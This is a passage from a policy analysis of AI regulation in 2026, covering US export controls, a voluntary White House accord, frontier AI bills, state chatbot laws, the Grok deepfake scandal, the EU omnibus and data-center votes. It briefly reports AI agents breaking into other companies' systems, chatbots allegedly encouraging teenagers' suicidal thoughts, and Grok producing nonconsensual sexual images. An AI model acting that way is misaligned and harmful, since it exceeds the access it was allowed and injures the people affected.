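In mid-July the White House launched the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report, cited a person familiar with the plans who said that the government would have to approve which partners received new models. Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own partners. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

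The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. The June order already provided for the government to "collaborate" with developers on choosing partners, which could mean anything from advice to a veto. Sacks was still unhappy. On the day of the CNBC report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that nearly matched the American ones, and he warned that the United States would lose the race "if we bog ourselves down".

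The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework for reviewing models, according to a law firm summary by Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that the White House met AI companies on 4 August to discuss the finished framework, and that Senate Democrats complained of "unpredictable" governance. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so only participating companies would know the details.

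There is a fair case for keeping the tests secret, since publishing them would help developers train models to pass and might show attackers which skills the NSA fears most. The case for keeping the procedure secret is weaker, because rules about which models are covered, how long a review takes and who decides would help an attacker very little.

In late September, the government also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until it had secured American systems, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

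By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House accord. Besides the internal controls and outside audits, the companies promised to have board committees read the auditors' reports. They also promised to work on keeping their systems from hacking "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

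NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) noted that the companies were already doing some of what they agreed to or had previously promised to do it. The accord acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. However, Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

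Trump then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

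The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed on some. By 31 December, each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to convene its board committee, Stan reported. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and the deadlines did not change that.

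These auditors will check companies against standards that the companies write themselves, whereas garages that inspect cars apply a state's standard. The companies also choose their auditors. Still, their promises have become steadily more specific since June, as people like Ball expected of a voluntary system.

### Congress and the midterms

Congress considered many AI bills but passed none. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, including one that would have required incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy had a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and the Republican Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Senators told Stanciuc that none of these proposals was advancing (*Sen.John Kennedy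 will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

Members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI than before but expected it to take time, according to McDaniel (2026), *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. By late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election dealt with electricity costs, and News From The States (2026), in *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, described it as relatively toothless.

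Electricity was a natural campaign issue because voters in both parties objected to data centers' power use and effect on bills. This put Republicans in a difficult position because Trump wanted to build more data centers. Asked whether this could hurt his party in November, Trump said that the technology companies would make communities "happy". AI safety was a less local issue. A mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported by The Straits Times, found that 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development.

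The industry's political donations were also visible. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. The donation made it easy for Democrats to link Trump to AI companies, but it also risked the kind of partisan split over AI that had weakened the response to FTX.

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The president's party nearly always loses House seats in a midterm election, and voters still ranked AI below the economy, so the result should not be read as a vote on AI. It matters more because, from January 2027, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills come to a vote, which will let them block legislation.

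### Three bills and a veto

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues describe a common structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run an evaluation system and the government could block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
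| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Rules before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval for every advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce secretary can block them |
| Other main feature | The least prescriptive of the three | A full licensing system | Developers are liable for unintended actions that their models take against others |

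The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much a company puts into developing them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would take effect 18 months after becoming law. If a president signed it in July 2027, those provisions would begin in January 2029, when the next presidential term starts.

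None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. Eighteen months earlier, the main AI proposal in Congress had been a ban on state AI laws.

All three will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless their sponsors reintroduce them. For now they are useful as drafts, and ready drafts helped produce most of the laws passed quickly after earlier scandals. Trahan is still negotiating with Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act but has not signed on to the revised one.

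Even a Democratic Congress would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. If Democrats held 51 Senate seats, they would need nine Republicans to overcome a filibuster and 16 to override a veto.

On the day he signed the accord, Trump said, "I will never stifle the growth" of AI. He therefore seems likely to veto any bill resembling the SAFE AI Act. He might also veto the MONITOR Act, even though Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the administration already does. A licensing statute would probably require officials to apply stated criteria and let companies challenge adverse decisions in court. The current arrangement lets officials restrict one company and clear another, so a president who likes that freedom has a reason to oppose the bill.

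To illustrate the effect of the veto with invented figures, suppose a bill has a 50 percent chance of passing both chambers. If the president is 20 percent likely to sign it and Congress is 5 percent likely to override a veto, the bill has a 12 percent chance of becoming law. With a president who is 90 percent likely to sign, that chance rises to about 45 percent. This suggests that the 2028 election could improve the chances of a frontier AI statute as much as a large scandal would.

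The most likely way around a veto is to attach an AI measure to a bill the president needs. The obvious candidate is the annual defense bill. Congress overrode Trump's 2020 veto of that bill, and Republican leaders considered using it in 2025 to ban state AI laws. A veto threat can also lead sponsors to weaken their bill in advance.

### A capability instead of a scandal

Mythos departed from the usual sequence of a scandal because the company itself published the bad news and the harm was a forecast. Voters were already uneasy about AI, but no widespread anger at Anthropic prompted the government to act in June.

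The Mythos announcement was sudden and alarming enough to meet some of Thomas Birkland's conditions for a focusing event, but no particular community suffered. The most likely explanation for the government's speed is that its own systems were in danger, as were banks and utilities it would have to rescue. Officials may be much less willing to tolerate risks when they are among the likely victims.

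The summer's hacking incidents were closer to an ordinary scandal, because they had victims and people who wanted to expose them. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined consumer, family and AI safety groups in citing a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and several whistleblowers' accounts. The groups asked for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and no override of strong state laws. The government responded with only the voluntary accord, even though a danger that had hurt nobody led to two models being taken off the market.

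This is the reverse of what the backlash theory predicts, and there are several possible reasons. The known victims were mostly organizations, which attract less sympathy than a sick child. Export controls were also a poor tool for the second problem, because they govern who may obtain a model, and some of the incidents involved models that the companies had not released. And the administration had just seen how much its June directive disrupted, including its own policy of promoting American AI abroad. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) describes the conflict between the two.

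Another possible explanation for the June export controls is that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" because it refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge found that designation unconstitutional. Allies of the administration denied that the dispute led to the export controls. The restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later are evidence against the punishment explanation, since OpenAI's Greg Brockman was one of Trump's largest donors. But OpenAI was allowed a limited launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw products already in use.

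The theory is more accurate about Congress. It predicts that a statute must pass several veto points and an order need not, and the federal record closely matches this. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models with one letter and lifted the restrictions with another. No frontier AI bill reached the floor of either chamber before the election.

It is also too early to call Congress's inaction a failure of the theory. By early December, eight months had passed since the Mythos announcement. The 1938 drug law took about as long, even with a bill already pending, and Dodd-Frank took much longer after the financial crisis. So far Congress has responded with much stronger draft bills. In late 2025 Republican leaders were still trying to stop states from regulating AI, and a year later one Republican had put her name to a bill that could limit how fast AI advances.

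The episode exposes further flaws in the simple hazard calculation. It would have given the June controls almost no chance of happening, because there was no visible harm to count. It also assumes that a permissive regime ends once and permanently, whereas this one lapsed for 18 days and then partly recovered. A company using such a calculation needs a separate estimate for short executive interventions, based on what new models can do.

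### Whether the light touch survived

In its analysis of the June order, CSIS argues that the fear of Mythos did little to change the administration's approach, and that the order was unlikely to change what companies did because most of the large developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. CSIS blames the influence of technology executives, who got the signing postponed and the review period cut. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) similarly describes the order as putting off a decision.

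CSIS was writing about the order of 2 June and did not mention the export controls that followed ten days later. But much of what came after supports its view. The controls lasted less than three weeks, the accord has no penalties, the review framework is voluntary, and Trump has kept promising not to restrain the industry.

Other observers saw a large change even in the order itself, which contained no obligations for developers. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* called it a "fundamental shift". This became the more common view after the export controls. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, wrote that the United States was regulating AI in a way it had said it would not, and that its "volatile" approach confused markets without improving security. Just Security argued that shutting down a model already on sale,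 without a public process, suggests that access to American AI will depend on case-by-case decisions. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress called this a "de facto licensing system".

The disagreement is partly about whether to judge the written rules or the way officials use their power. CSIS is right about the written rules, and the order still rules out mandatory licensing. But for about four weeks from 12 June, the two companies with the most closely watched models could not sell their newest ones freely until officials agreed. Axios' *AI+ Government* fairly described the administration's moves as steering the technology, though not as regulation in the European sense.

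A company refusing a request would settle whether the system is voluntary. If OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 to everyone in June without consequences, the system would have been voluntary in practice as well as in name. OpenAI did not try, and Anthropic's two weeks offline were a good reason not to. The quieter months since July are also hard to interpret, because companies would cooperate with either a voluntary system they liked or a compulsory one they feared.

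"Licensing" may overstate how formal the present arrangement is. The maker of a new drug knows what evidence the Food and Drug Administration expects, roughly how long a review will take and how to appeal. Anthropic had no such information in June, and outsiders still could not read the review framework in October. A company could reasonably prefer the MONITOR Act's formal approval system to the present arrangement, even though the act is far stricter on paper.

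## State, local and foreign reactions to visible AI harms

In June 2026 the US government forced two AI models off the market over a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. State, local and foreign governments were mostly reacting to visible harms, such as teenagers' deaths, sexualized images of real women and rising electricity bills. Some passed strict laws within months, others loosened existing rules, and the European Union did both in a single law.

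### Chatbots and children

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. The public learned of the chatbot's possible role that October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI. In January 2025 Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 243, a bill to regulate "companion" chatbots, which people use for company rather than for a task.

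SB 243 was still in the legislature in August 2025 when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, just under a year after Garcia's lawsuit and 48 days after the Raines'.

SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. An earlier version would have barred companies from using unpredictable rewards to keep people talking,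 but legislators removed that part.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed Assembly Bill 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said the bill was so broad that it might end up banning minors from using these products altogether. He was responding to the same deaths in both decisions, so the bill's breadth is a likely reason for the different outcomes. Technology industry groups had also campaigned against AB 1064, and their opposition may have mattered as much as its wording.

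Companies changed their products at about the same speed. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI announced in late October that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. It's hard to tell how much of this was due to SB 243. Character.AI was already facing a trial because a federal judge had refused in May to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit. It agreed to settle in January 2026.

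Before California acted, Republican-led Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots in March 2025, and New York passed one on AI companions that May. Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in early 2026. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June a growing number of Republican- and Democratic-led states were restricting how chatbots interact with people, especially children.

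The White House tried to stop other state AI rules but left room for state laws that protect children. It said Trump's December 2025 order would not target those laws, and its March 2026 legislative framework would have let states keep their authority over children's safety, according to AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable*.

### Grok and the British regulator

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (TheyWorkForYou, 2026), a letter to the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, with 48 signatures, cited a campaign group's estimate that Grok had produced three million photorealistic sexualized images, including thousands that appeared to show children.

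Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, contacted X on Monday 5 January 2026 and gave it until Friday to explain itself (Ofcom, 2026). It opened a formal investigation the following Monday. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to block a service in Britain.

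Kendall wanted Ofcom to move faster. Paying users could still make such images with Grok, which she called "an insult" in the UK government's *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool*. She expected Ofcom to announce its next steps "in days not weeks" and promised her full support if it decided to block the service. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK presses Ofcom on X's Grok probe timeline, prepares for intimate-image offenses* that on 12 January she also pressed Ofcom to publish a detailed timeline.

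In its update of 3 February, Ofcom replied that investigations like this one "typically" take months. It had to collect evidence, send X any provisional decision, and consider X's response before making a final one. It said a fair process was essential for its decisions to "stick". That is a reasonable defense, since a company with Musk's resources could challenge a hasty fine in court, and a defeat for Ofcom might encourage other companies to resist.

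Nine months after opening its investigation into X, Ofcom had still not reached a decision. On 14 October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), it said it was moving on to deciding whether X had broken the law. Ofcom had found that some users could see pornography without proving their age. X had since changed its systems, so Ofcom narrowed the rest of its inquiry to illegal content and how X handles complaints.

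Ofcom's investigation may have changed X's behavior long before any ruling. Three days after it began, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images. But The News International cites a Reuters report that Grok kept producing sexualized images, even when users said the people in them had not consented. Britain's data protection regulator and the European Commission opened their own investigations within weeks, so Ofcom was only one source of pressure.

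Ministers could move faster where Parliament had already passed a law. A 2025 act had made it a crime to create intimate images of someone without consent, or to ask for them, but the government had not yet brought that offense into force. The Independent reported that Kendall told MPs on 12 January that the offense would take effect "this week". IAPP's *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban* reports that it took effect on 6 February instead, because the government used a procedure for starting parts of an act early.

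A Liberal Democrat peer pointed out in the House of Lords that the government had had this power for months, and asked why it had waited until people were "victimised on an industrial scale" (Westminster Brief's *Social Media*). The scandal made an existing law urgent. Ministers were also asking Ofcom to move faster than they had themselves, which is easier when an independent regulator will take the blame for the delay.

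The Online Safety Act had another gap, which neither Ofcom nor ministers could close quickly. The Act mainly covers services where users share content, search services, and pornography. Suppose someone asks the Grok account on X for a fake nude picture of a colleague and the account posts it. The Act covers that image because other users can see it. But Ofcom said it could not investigate how the separate Grok app created the same picture if the picture stayed in the app. It could only consider whether the app needed age checks as a provider of pornography.

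Closing the gap would mean deciding what general duties chatbot makers should have. Kendall had said before the scandal that the government would look at this. Meanwhile, Ofcom worked on the narrower problem. In September it warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

### A ban inside a simplification package

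In November 2025, a few weeks before the Grok scandal, the European Commission proposed loosening the AI Act. Its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was part of a broader effort to cut the cost of EU rules for business and contained no ban on intimate images. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added one to their negotiating positions in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) described the ban as coming "in the wake of the Grok scandal".

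The European Parliament approved the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The ban in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers AI-made child sexual abuse material. It also covers realistic images, video and audio, made without consent, of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in explicit sexual activity. The ban on nonconsensual images excludes cartoons, physically impossible depictions, and medical uses with the person's explicit consent.

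A company breaks the rule if it sells a system intended for making the banned material, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. An ordinary image generator that anyone can easily prompt to digitally undress a celebrity could therefore be illegal, even if its maker never intended that use. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the problem, and the maker must also respond when people report ways around them. A user breaks the rule only by making the banned material with the system.

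The ban targets a narrow harm, but it applies to almost every company that sells an image generator in Europe. In effect, it requires each of them to maintain and keep improving safeguards, which is close to a general duty of care for one kind of misuse.

The same package postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to December 2027, and those on systems built into regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, to August 2028. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but the package now only requires them to take measures that support this. The Commission had wanted to drop this duty on companies altogether, but Parliament insisted on keeping some version of it.

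There was a practical case for the delay. Under the Act, a company that follows official technical standards can presume it complies with the law. The European Parliament's research service notes that the bodies writing the standards for high-risk systems missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one of those standards had appeared by October 2026. Without them, a hospital supplier would have had to guess what regulators would accept.

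The Commission proposed that the duties begin only once it confirmed the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council rejected this in favor of fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if most of the standards are still missing in late 2027, the same argument for delay can be made again.

Putting the ban and the delay in one law probably made the delay easier to vote for. The US Congress did something similar in 1996 when it loosened its zero-risk rule for pesticides and added extra protection for children. The Council of the EU's adoption announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, presents the package as both a step toward competitiveness and a defense of fundamental values. No vote shows how many members would have supported the delay alone, though the 174 abstentions suggest some disliked part of the bargain.

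In most earlier scandals that led to quick laws, somebody had already drafted a strict bill. In this case, the existing bill was meant to loosen the rules, and lawmakers responded to the scandal by adding a strict provision while still going ahead with the loosening.

### Colorado's AI Act and other broad state laws

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in May 2024. It applied to "high-risk" systems that help make important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. Companies that built or used these systems had to assess their likely effects in advance and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people worse because of characteristics such as race or age.

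Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Colorado's AI law on 17 May 2024 despite what he called "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators failed to amend it in their 2025 regular session, then postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. xAI sued to stop the law, and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer while a replacement was pending (Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026.

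Colorado's new law covers automated decision-making technology when it materially influences an important decision. It requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It drops the earlier law's duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and its impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

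Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader in the state senate, sponsored both laws. He told CBS News (2026) that the 2024 law "was pretty aggressive" and that he might have been "a little bit ahead of my time".

Goodwin attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, which it also sees in Trump's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's delay. The law's design also made it vulnerable, because the long gap between signing and enforcement gave opponents several legislative sessions to attack it before anyone in Colorado had benefited from it or spent much on complying. Such a law has few defenders, according to Eric Patashnik's account of why reforms last.

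Few people would have known that they needed the law. If hiring software offers interviews to 30 percent of men and 27 percent of equally qualified women, 30 of every 1,000 women who apply miss an interview because of the difference. But the software turns down 730 of those women, and none of them can tell whether she is one of the 30. The employers, hospitals and landlords who would have had to pay for assessments knew that the law would affect them.

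Governors of both parties have blocked broad AI bills. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. In March 2025 Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's AI law. Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, helped stall a broad bill in 2024 and 2025. Texas legislators narrowed a sweeping proposal to a law aimed mostly at intentional misuse.

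ABC News reports that these governors saw the bills as too onerous for the industry, and that legislators have since returned with more targeted ones. Governors may be quicker than legislators to object because voters hold them responsible for the whole state's economy. A legislator can propose strict rules and leave the governor to worry about whether AI companies will expand elsewhere.

### Data centers on the ballot

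Many Americans have encountered AI's downsides through data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI models run on. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side opposing data centers won every vote except one in Harwood, North Dakota.

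Ohio had 21 of the data center measures. Four Ohio communities, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, roughly what 20,000 American homes use, and five others, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centers outright (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In June, Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, had already been on track to become the first California city with a ban (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*).

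These results show strong feeling in the places that voted, but they are a poor sample of the country because a measure usually reaches a local ballot when residents or officials are already worried about a project. Some of the Illinois votes were only advisory. A Bowling Green State University poll from October is a better sign of wider opinion. In it, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, though the debate was especially loud in Ohio.

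Voters' complaints about data centers were mostly about local effects. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions energy bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organizers have been fighting for years. None of these concerns is about what AI models do. A town's ban on a data center doesn't make AI models safer, and the company can build elsewhere, perhaps at greater expense.

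The votes still matter for forecasting the backlash against AI, because a town can pass a ban by ballot measure with a single majority vote, which avoids most veto points. The White House framework would also have let states decide where to put data centers.

Statewide pauses have been harder to win. Legislators in New York and several other states introduced moratorium bills in early 2026. Maine's legislature passed a temporary moratorium on large data centers in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project expected to bring jobs to a former paper mill in the town of Jay. Mills said a pause was otherwise reasonable.

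The November elections may help such bills. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the new governor-elect of Texas, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet to pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wanted to end a state tax exemption for data centers projected to cost about $3.3 billion. Both Texas candidates also campaigned on many other issues in a good year for Democrats, so their victories do not show that their positions on data centers won them votes.

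### What the fast laws had in common

The table compares how long each government took to respond. For laws that followed a scandal, the time runs from when the harm became widely known.

| Rule | Harm that prompted it | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Teenagers' deaths, first lawsuit in October 2024 | Signed in October 2025 | Just under a year |
| UK offense of creating intimate images | Grok images, around New Year 2026 | In force on 6 February 2026 | About five weeks |
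| EU ban on AI-made intimate images | Grok images, around New Year 2026 | Adopted on 29 June, in force on 2 December 2026 | About 6 months to adoption, 11 to taking effect |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | No single event | Published in July 2024, postponed in 2026 | Over three years from publication to taking effect |
| Colorado's AI Act | No single event | Signed in May 2024, replaced in May 2026 | Never took effect |

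Each of the quick laws addressed harm to victims the public could picture, mostly women and children. Each also had a legislative vehicle ready. Padilla had introduced SB 243 months before the Raines sued, Britain's Parliament had already created the relevant offense, and the EU was already amending the AI Act. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of sympathetic victims from the effect of having a vehicle ready.

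Earlier cases had not led to a ban. In September 2023, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them, and the story made news around the world. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act three months later, but its rule on deepfakes only required people to label them. By 2026 the images came from a chatbot owned by one of the most famous men in the world and appeared on a network that politicians and journalists use every day. That gave people a company to blame, which fits Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee's account of how scandals work.

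It also helped that hardly anyone was willing to defend the practice. A ban on using AI to undress strangers in images barely affects honest users. Colorado's original law, by contrast, would have created work for thousands of organizations that had done nothing wrong, giving each a reason to ask for an exemption or a delay.

A bill's chances of passing may depend as much on how many companies must comply as on whether there are victims. Illinois's audit law, which also requires developers of large advanced models to have plans for preventing catastrophes, passed the legislature almost unanimously in 2026. Nobody had died in an AI-caused catastrophe, and the law's duties were general, but they applied only to a small group of very large companies, so no local business had to worry about the cost.

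General rules can also last if the people they protect know that the rules protect them. The British government had favored letting AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owner objected. AI Central reports that 88 percent of respondents to the government's online survey wanted stronger copyright protection and 3 percent supported its plan. By March 2026 the government had dropped the plan. The respondents were not a random sample, since anyone could answer, and musicians and writers had good reason to. Unlike the women whom hiring software turned down, they knew what they stood to lose. AI Central counts this as one of three Western retreats from regulating AI, but the plan the government dropped would have loosened the rules.

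## How companies plan for rules that may not last

Companies have to decide how much to spend preparing for rules that might arrive, change or disappear before the spending pays off. An employer that spent 2025 preparing for Colorado's AI Act may have paid for impact assessments that the state no longer requires. But a chatbot company that did nothing about its teenage users that year faced lawsuits, a new California law and a hurried redesign.

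### Why lenient rules can still discourage investment

A company cannot get its money back from a half-finished data center in a town that has just banned data centers. When spending is irreversible and the rules might change, waiting is valuable because the company can still invest later. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out this theory in a 1994 book, which treats the opportunity to invest as something like a stock option, worth keeping until the holder knows more.

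Suppose a data center costs $100 million. It will be worth $150 million if the permissive rules last and $70 million if the state imposes costly restrictions, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Building today gains $10 million on average. If the company waits a year for an election that will decide the rules, it will build only if they stay permissive, so it has an even chance of gaining $50 million. That chance is worth about $23 million today at a discount rate of 10 percent. Waiting is therefore worth more than twice as much as building now, even though the current rules are lenient and building would be profitable on average.

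Competition can reverse the result. If rivals would win customers during the year of waiting, leaving the center worth only $120 million in the good case, waiting would be worth about $9 million and the company should build now. This may be why AI developers have kept spending heavily under rules they don't trust to last.

The better evidence comes from electricity. From the late 1990s many US states adopted renewable portfolio standards, which require utilities to get a minimum share of their power from sources such as wind. Fabrizio (2011), in *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, noted that similar policies led to very different amounts of building. After adopting them, New York gained an average of 222 megawatts a year, Maryland 34 and New Jersey 3. These raw figures prove little, because New York is larger and has more room for wind farms.

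Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, tested whether companies invest less in states whose rules they distrust. Some states had passed laws opening their electricity markets to competition and later repealed them, which Fabrizio treated as a sign that the state's other rules might not last. Companies invested less in new renewable plants in those states. The repealed laws were not about renewable energy, so investors seem to have drawn a general lesson about the state. States that repeal laws may also differ from their neighbors in other ways, but the result is consistent with distrust reducing investment.

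Holburn (2012) compared two governments that set early targets for renewable power. Texas aimed for 5,880 megawatts by 2015 and had far surpassed that by 2010, while Ontario aimed for 2,700 megawatts by 2010 and barely reached half. Holburn argues that higher regulatory risk in Ontario was one of several causes of the difference, but comparing two cases can't establish how much it contributed.

*Uncertainty and Innovation in Renewable Energy*, a broader study by Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues, found that rising economic and policy uncertainty led to a lasting fall in green energy patents across 81 economies from 1976 to 2020. The fall was larger where environmental rules were less strict, so lenient rules apparently did not protect innovators from uncertainty. However, the study's measure of uncertainty covers much more than doubts about regulation.

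Evidence about AI is mostly anecdotal. After the June export controls on Anthropic's models, the cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might now hesitate to release a model. Ten days later OpenAI limited a launch, but because the administration had asked it to, which is a more direct kind of deterrence. Linthicum also expected the government and Anthropic to resolve their dispute within 48 hours, but it took 18 days.

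Governments can make investors less reluctant by promising to compensate them if the rules change. But a promise made after a reversal comes too late to encourage investment. The owners of Germany's nuclear plants, for example, waited ten years for a settlement.

### Whether to build for a stricter standard now

Suppose a company plans to sell a new product for five years. Meeting a stricter standard that may become law would cost $10 million now. Meeting it later would cost $30 million, because engineers would have to rework a system that customers already use. If the hazard rate is 0.1 a year, the standard has about a 39 percent chance of becoming law in that time. The expected cost of the retrofit is about $11.8 million, so meeting the standard now is cheaper on average.

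That comparison treats a dollar spent in four years like a dollar spent today. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a $30 million retrofit in year three costs only about $22 million in today's money. The expected cost, averaged over all possible dates, falls to about $9.5 million, which makes waiting slightly cheaper.

| Hazard rate | Chance of the strict rule within five years | Expected retrofit cost, undiscounted | Expected retrofit cost, discounted at 10% | Cheaper choice after discounting |
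|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22% | $6.6 million | $5.3 million | Wait |
| 0.1 | 39% | $11.8 million | $9.5 million | Wait, narrowly |
| 0.25 | 71% | $21.4 million | $17.7 million | Build now |

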